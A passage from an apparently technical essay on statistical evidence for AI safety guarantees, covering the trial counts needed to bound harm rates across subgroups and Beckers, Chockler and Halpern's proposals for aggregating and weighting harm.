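*SubROC* (2025), which looks for groups where a classifier performs unusually well or badly, guards against chance findings more directly. It searches one part of the data and tests the groups it finds on the rest, comparing each group with 1,000 random subsets of the same size and the same balance of outcomes. It then applies a correction that limits the expected proportion of false discoveries, even when the groups overlap. Without this correction, testing 1,000 groups with ordinary performance at the usual 5% level would produce about 50 false discoveries.

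Teng and Lin tested whether their algorithm for finding suitable subgroups could detect patterns planted in real data. They altered records from a Michigan experiment on letters encouraging people to vote, so that younger people in small households were more likely to receive a letter and the letter's effect depended on past voting and the share of women in the household. Their algorithm chose the right attribute at all five points where it divided the data, while a competing algorithm chose wrongly two or three times. Their algorithm can't correct for unmeasured confounders.

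### What the evidence costs

These searches can show that something is wrong, but a guarantee requires evidence that a group is safe. A small group may show no significant excess of harm because there is too little data about it.

Suppose a tester runs n independent trials and observes no harm. If the true rate were p, the chance of this would be (1 − p)ⁿ. To conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, that chance must be at most 5% when p is 1 in 10,000:

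n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.9999 ≈ 29,956

A bound for each of 50 subgroups requires this many trials in every subgroup. But if all 50 true rates were just above the limit, two or three subgroups would probably pass by luck. A simple way to be 95% confident that every reported bound is correct is to allow each one an error probability of 0.1% instead of 5%.

| Claim, with no harm observed | Trials per subgroup | Total trials |
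|---|---|---|
| The overall rate is below 1 in 10,000 | – | About 30,000 |
| Each of 50 subgroups is below 1 in 10,000, at 95% confidence for each bound | 29,956 | About 1.5 million |
| All 50 subgroup bounds hold together, at 95% confidence | 69,074 | About 3.5 million |

The tester can reach a joint conclusion with only 1.5 million trials by deciding in advance to approve the system only if no harm occurs in any subgroup. Any subgroup that exceeded the limit would have at most a 5% chance of completing its own 29,956 trials without harm. The larger number of trials is necessary when the tester wants to report bounds for whichever subgroups pass.

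An overall test can give the same protection. If 1.5 million trials drawn at random from the population produce no harm, the overall rate is below about 1 in 500,000. The c/w_g bound then keeps the rate below 1 in 10,000 in every group with at least 2% of the population, including groups nobody has named.

A system must be very safe to get through so many trials without harm. Suppose the true rate is one in a million in every subgroup, a hundredth of the limit. The system has a 97% chance of getting through 30,000 trials without harm, but only a 22% chance of getting through 1.5 million and a 3% chance of getting through 3.5 million. Testers can plan to tolerate some harm, but they then need more trials. Allowing one case of harm in a subgroup raises the number of trials needed for a separate 95% bound from about 30,000 to 47,400.

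Small groups are the hardest to test. If a group makes up 0.1% of the population and testers sample at random, they need about 30 million trials to get 30,000 from that group. A village of 100 people can't provide 30,000 independent observations in a year. A proof based on a world model may need fewer trials of the system, but it still requires evidence that the model is accurate for the village.

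### Why keep an aggregate bound?

Besides needing less data, an aggregate bound measures total harm, which subgroup limits may not. Suppose the vaccine region can afford only one of two programmes. The first reduces the village rate from 40 to 30 per 1,000 and prevents 1,000 cases. The second reduces the town rate from 6 to 4 per 1,000 and prevents 1,800. A rule based only on the worst-off group favours the first programme, although 800 more people fall ill than under the second.

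The aggregate counts each person equally, wherever they live, and doesn't depend on how anyone draws the groups. Subgroup limits give whoever chooses the groups some power over who receives special protection.

These are good reasons to keep an aggregate bound, but not to rely on it alone, because a specification can contain several predicates. It is harder to decide what to do when reducing total harm requires more harm to a particular group.

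### When adding up harm gives the wrong answer

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, argue that adding up each person's expected harm can give unacceptable answers. If two policies each harm 1,000 people out of 100,000 to the same degree, we would still feel quite differently about one whose victims all came from an identifiable group, such as poor African-Americans, than about one whose victims were chosen at random. Similarly, a policy certain to harm one particular person has the same total expected harm as one that gives each of n people a 1/n chance of that harm.

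Adding up harms also implies that enough moderate headaches are worse than a premature death. The philosopher Alastair Norcross claims that most people reject this, however many headaches there are. Yet people accept that five million headache sufferers may drive to buy medicine, even if each runs a one-in-a-million risk of dying on the road. They also think that exposing five million people to the same risk from poisonous gas is worse than causing one death. So one death seems worse than the headaches, the headaches worse than the small risks, and the small risks worse than one death.

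Beckers and colleagues explain this apparent circle with probability weighting, which replaces each probability with the weight people give it. People treat the familiar risk of driving as almost zero and exaggerate the unfamiliar risk of gas.

This may describe people's judgements well, but it is a doubtful basis for a safety bound. In another of their examples, a driverless car has a one-in-a-million risk of a fatal accident per trip at the speed limit and half that risk at 80% of the limit. Buyers may treat both risks as zero and prefer the faster car. But over a billion trips, the faster cars would have about 1,000 fatal accidents and the slower ones about 500. Beckers and colleagues accept that policymakers can't simply copy how people weigh risks. They cite the period after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when many Americans drove instead of flying and road deaths rose.

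Their second proposal is to measure harm from a default, a level of well-being that people can reasonably expect. If an action causes an outcome below the default, the harm is the gap between that outcome and the lower of the default and the best result an alternative action would have produced. Maximising total well-being would favour killing a healthy passer-by to save five patients with the organs. But if the default is everyone's current state of health, leaving the passer-by alone harms nobody, so minimising total harm gives the acceptable answer.

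The default matters in medicine too. Suppose half of all patients with a disease die if untreated. One treatment cures 60% and does nothing for the rest, while another cures 80% and kills 20%. The death rate is 20% with either treatment, so a ceiling on deaths can't distinguish them, but doctors prefer the first. If the default is a cure, the first treatment harms 16% of patients and the second harms 20% under Beckers and colleagues' definition of harm.

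People can disagree about which default to compare an outcome with. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) describes a hypothetical patient who dies after an AI system misses an operable tumour. The family compares the outcome with what a human doctor would have found, while the hospital considers only outcomes that were possible under its policy of using the system. Whoever selects the baseline for a comparative safety predicate makes a similar choice.

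The third proposal deals directly with groups. The modeller lists the groups that a policy must not harm disproportionately, adds up the harm to everyone, and adds a penalty α if any listed group's average harm exceeds the overall average by more than β. With β set at 25 per 1,000, the two vaccine programmes compare as follows:

| | Total cases | Village rate minus overall rate, per 1,000 | Score |
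|---|---|---|---|
| Village programme | 8,400 | 21.6 | 8,400 |
| Town programme | 7,600 | 32.4 | 7,600 + α |

The village programme is better if α is more than 800. The penalty therefore represents how many additional cases society would accept to avoid concentrating harm on one group.

In this simple form, the penalty is the same size however far a group exceeds the threshold, so once the villages exceed it, further harm to them counts only as part of the total. If every available policy incurs the penalty, the ranking again depends only on the total, as Beckers and colleagues acknowledge.

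A large penalty can favour making other people worse off. If neither programme were available, raising the town rate from 6 to 13 per 1,000 would bring the village rate within 25 per 1,000 of the overall rate and remove the penalty. Total cases would rise from 9,400 to 15,700 and nobody in the villages would be safer, but the score would still improve if α were above 6,300. A fixed ceiling on the village rate avoids this problem, because harming people in the towns does not help to meet it.
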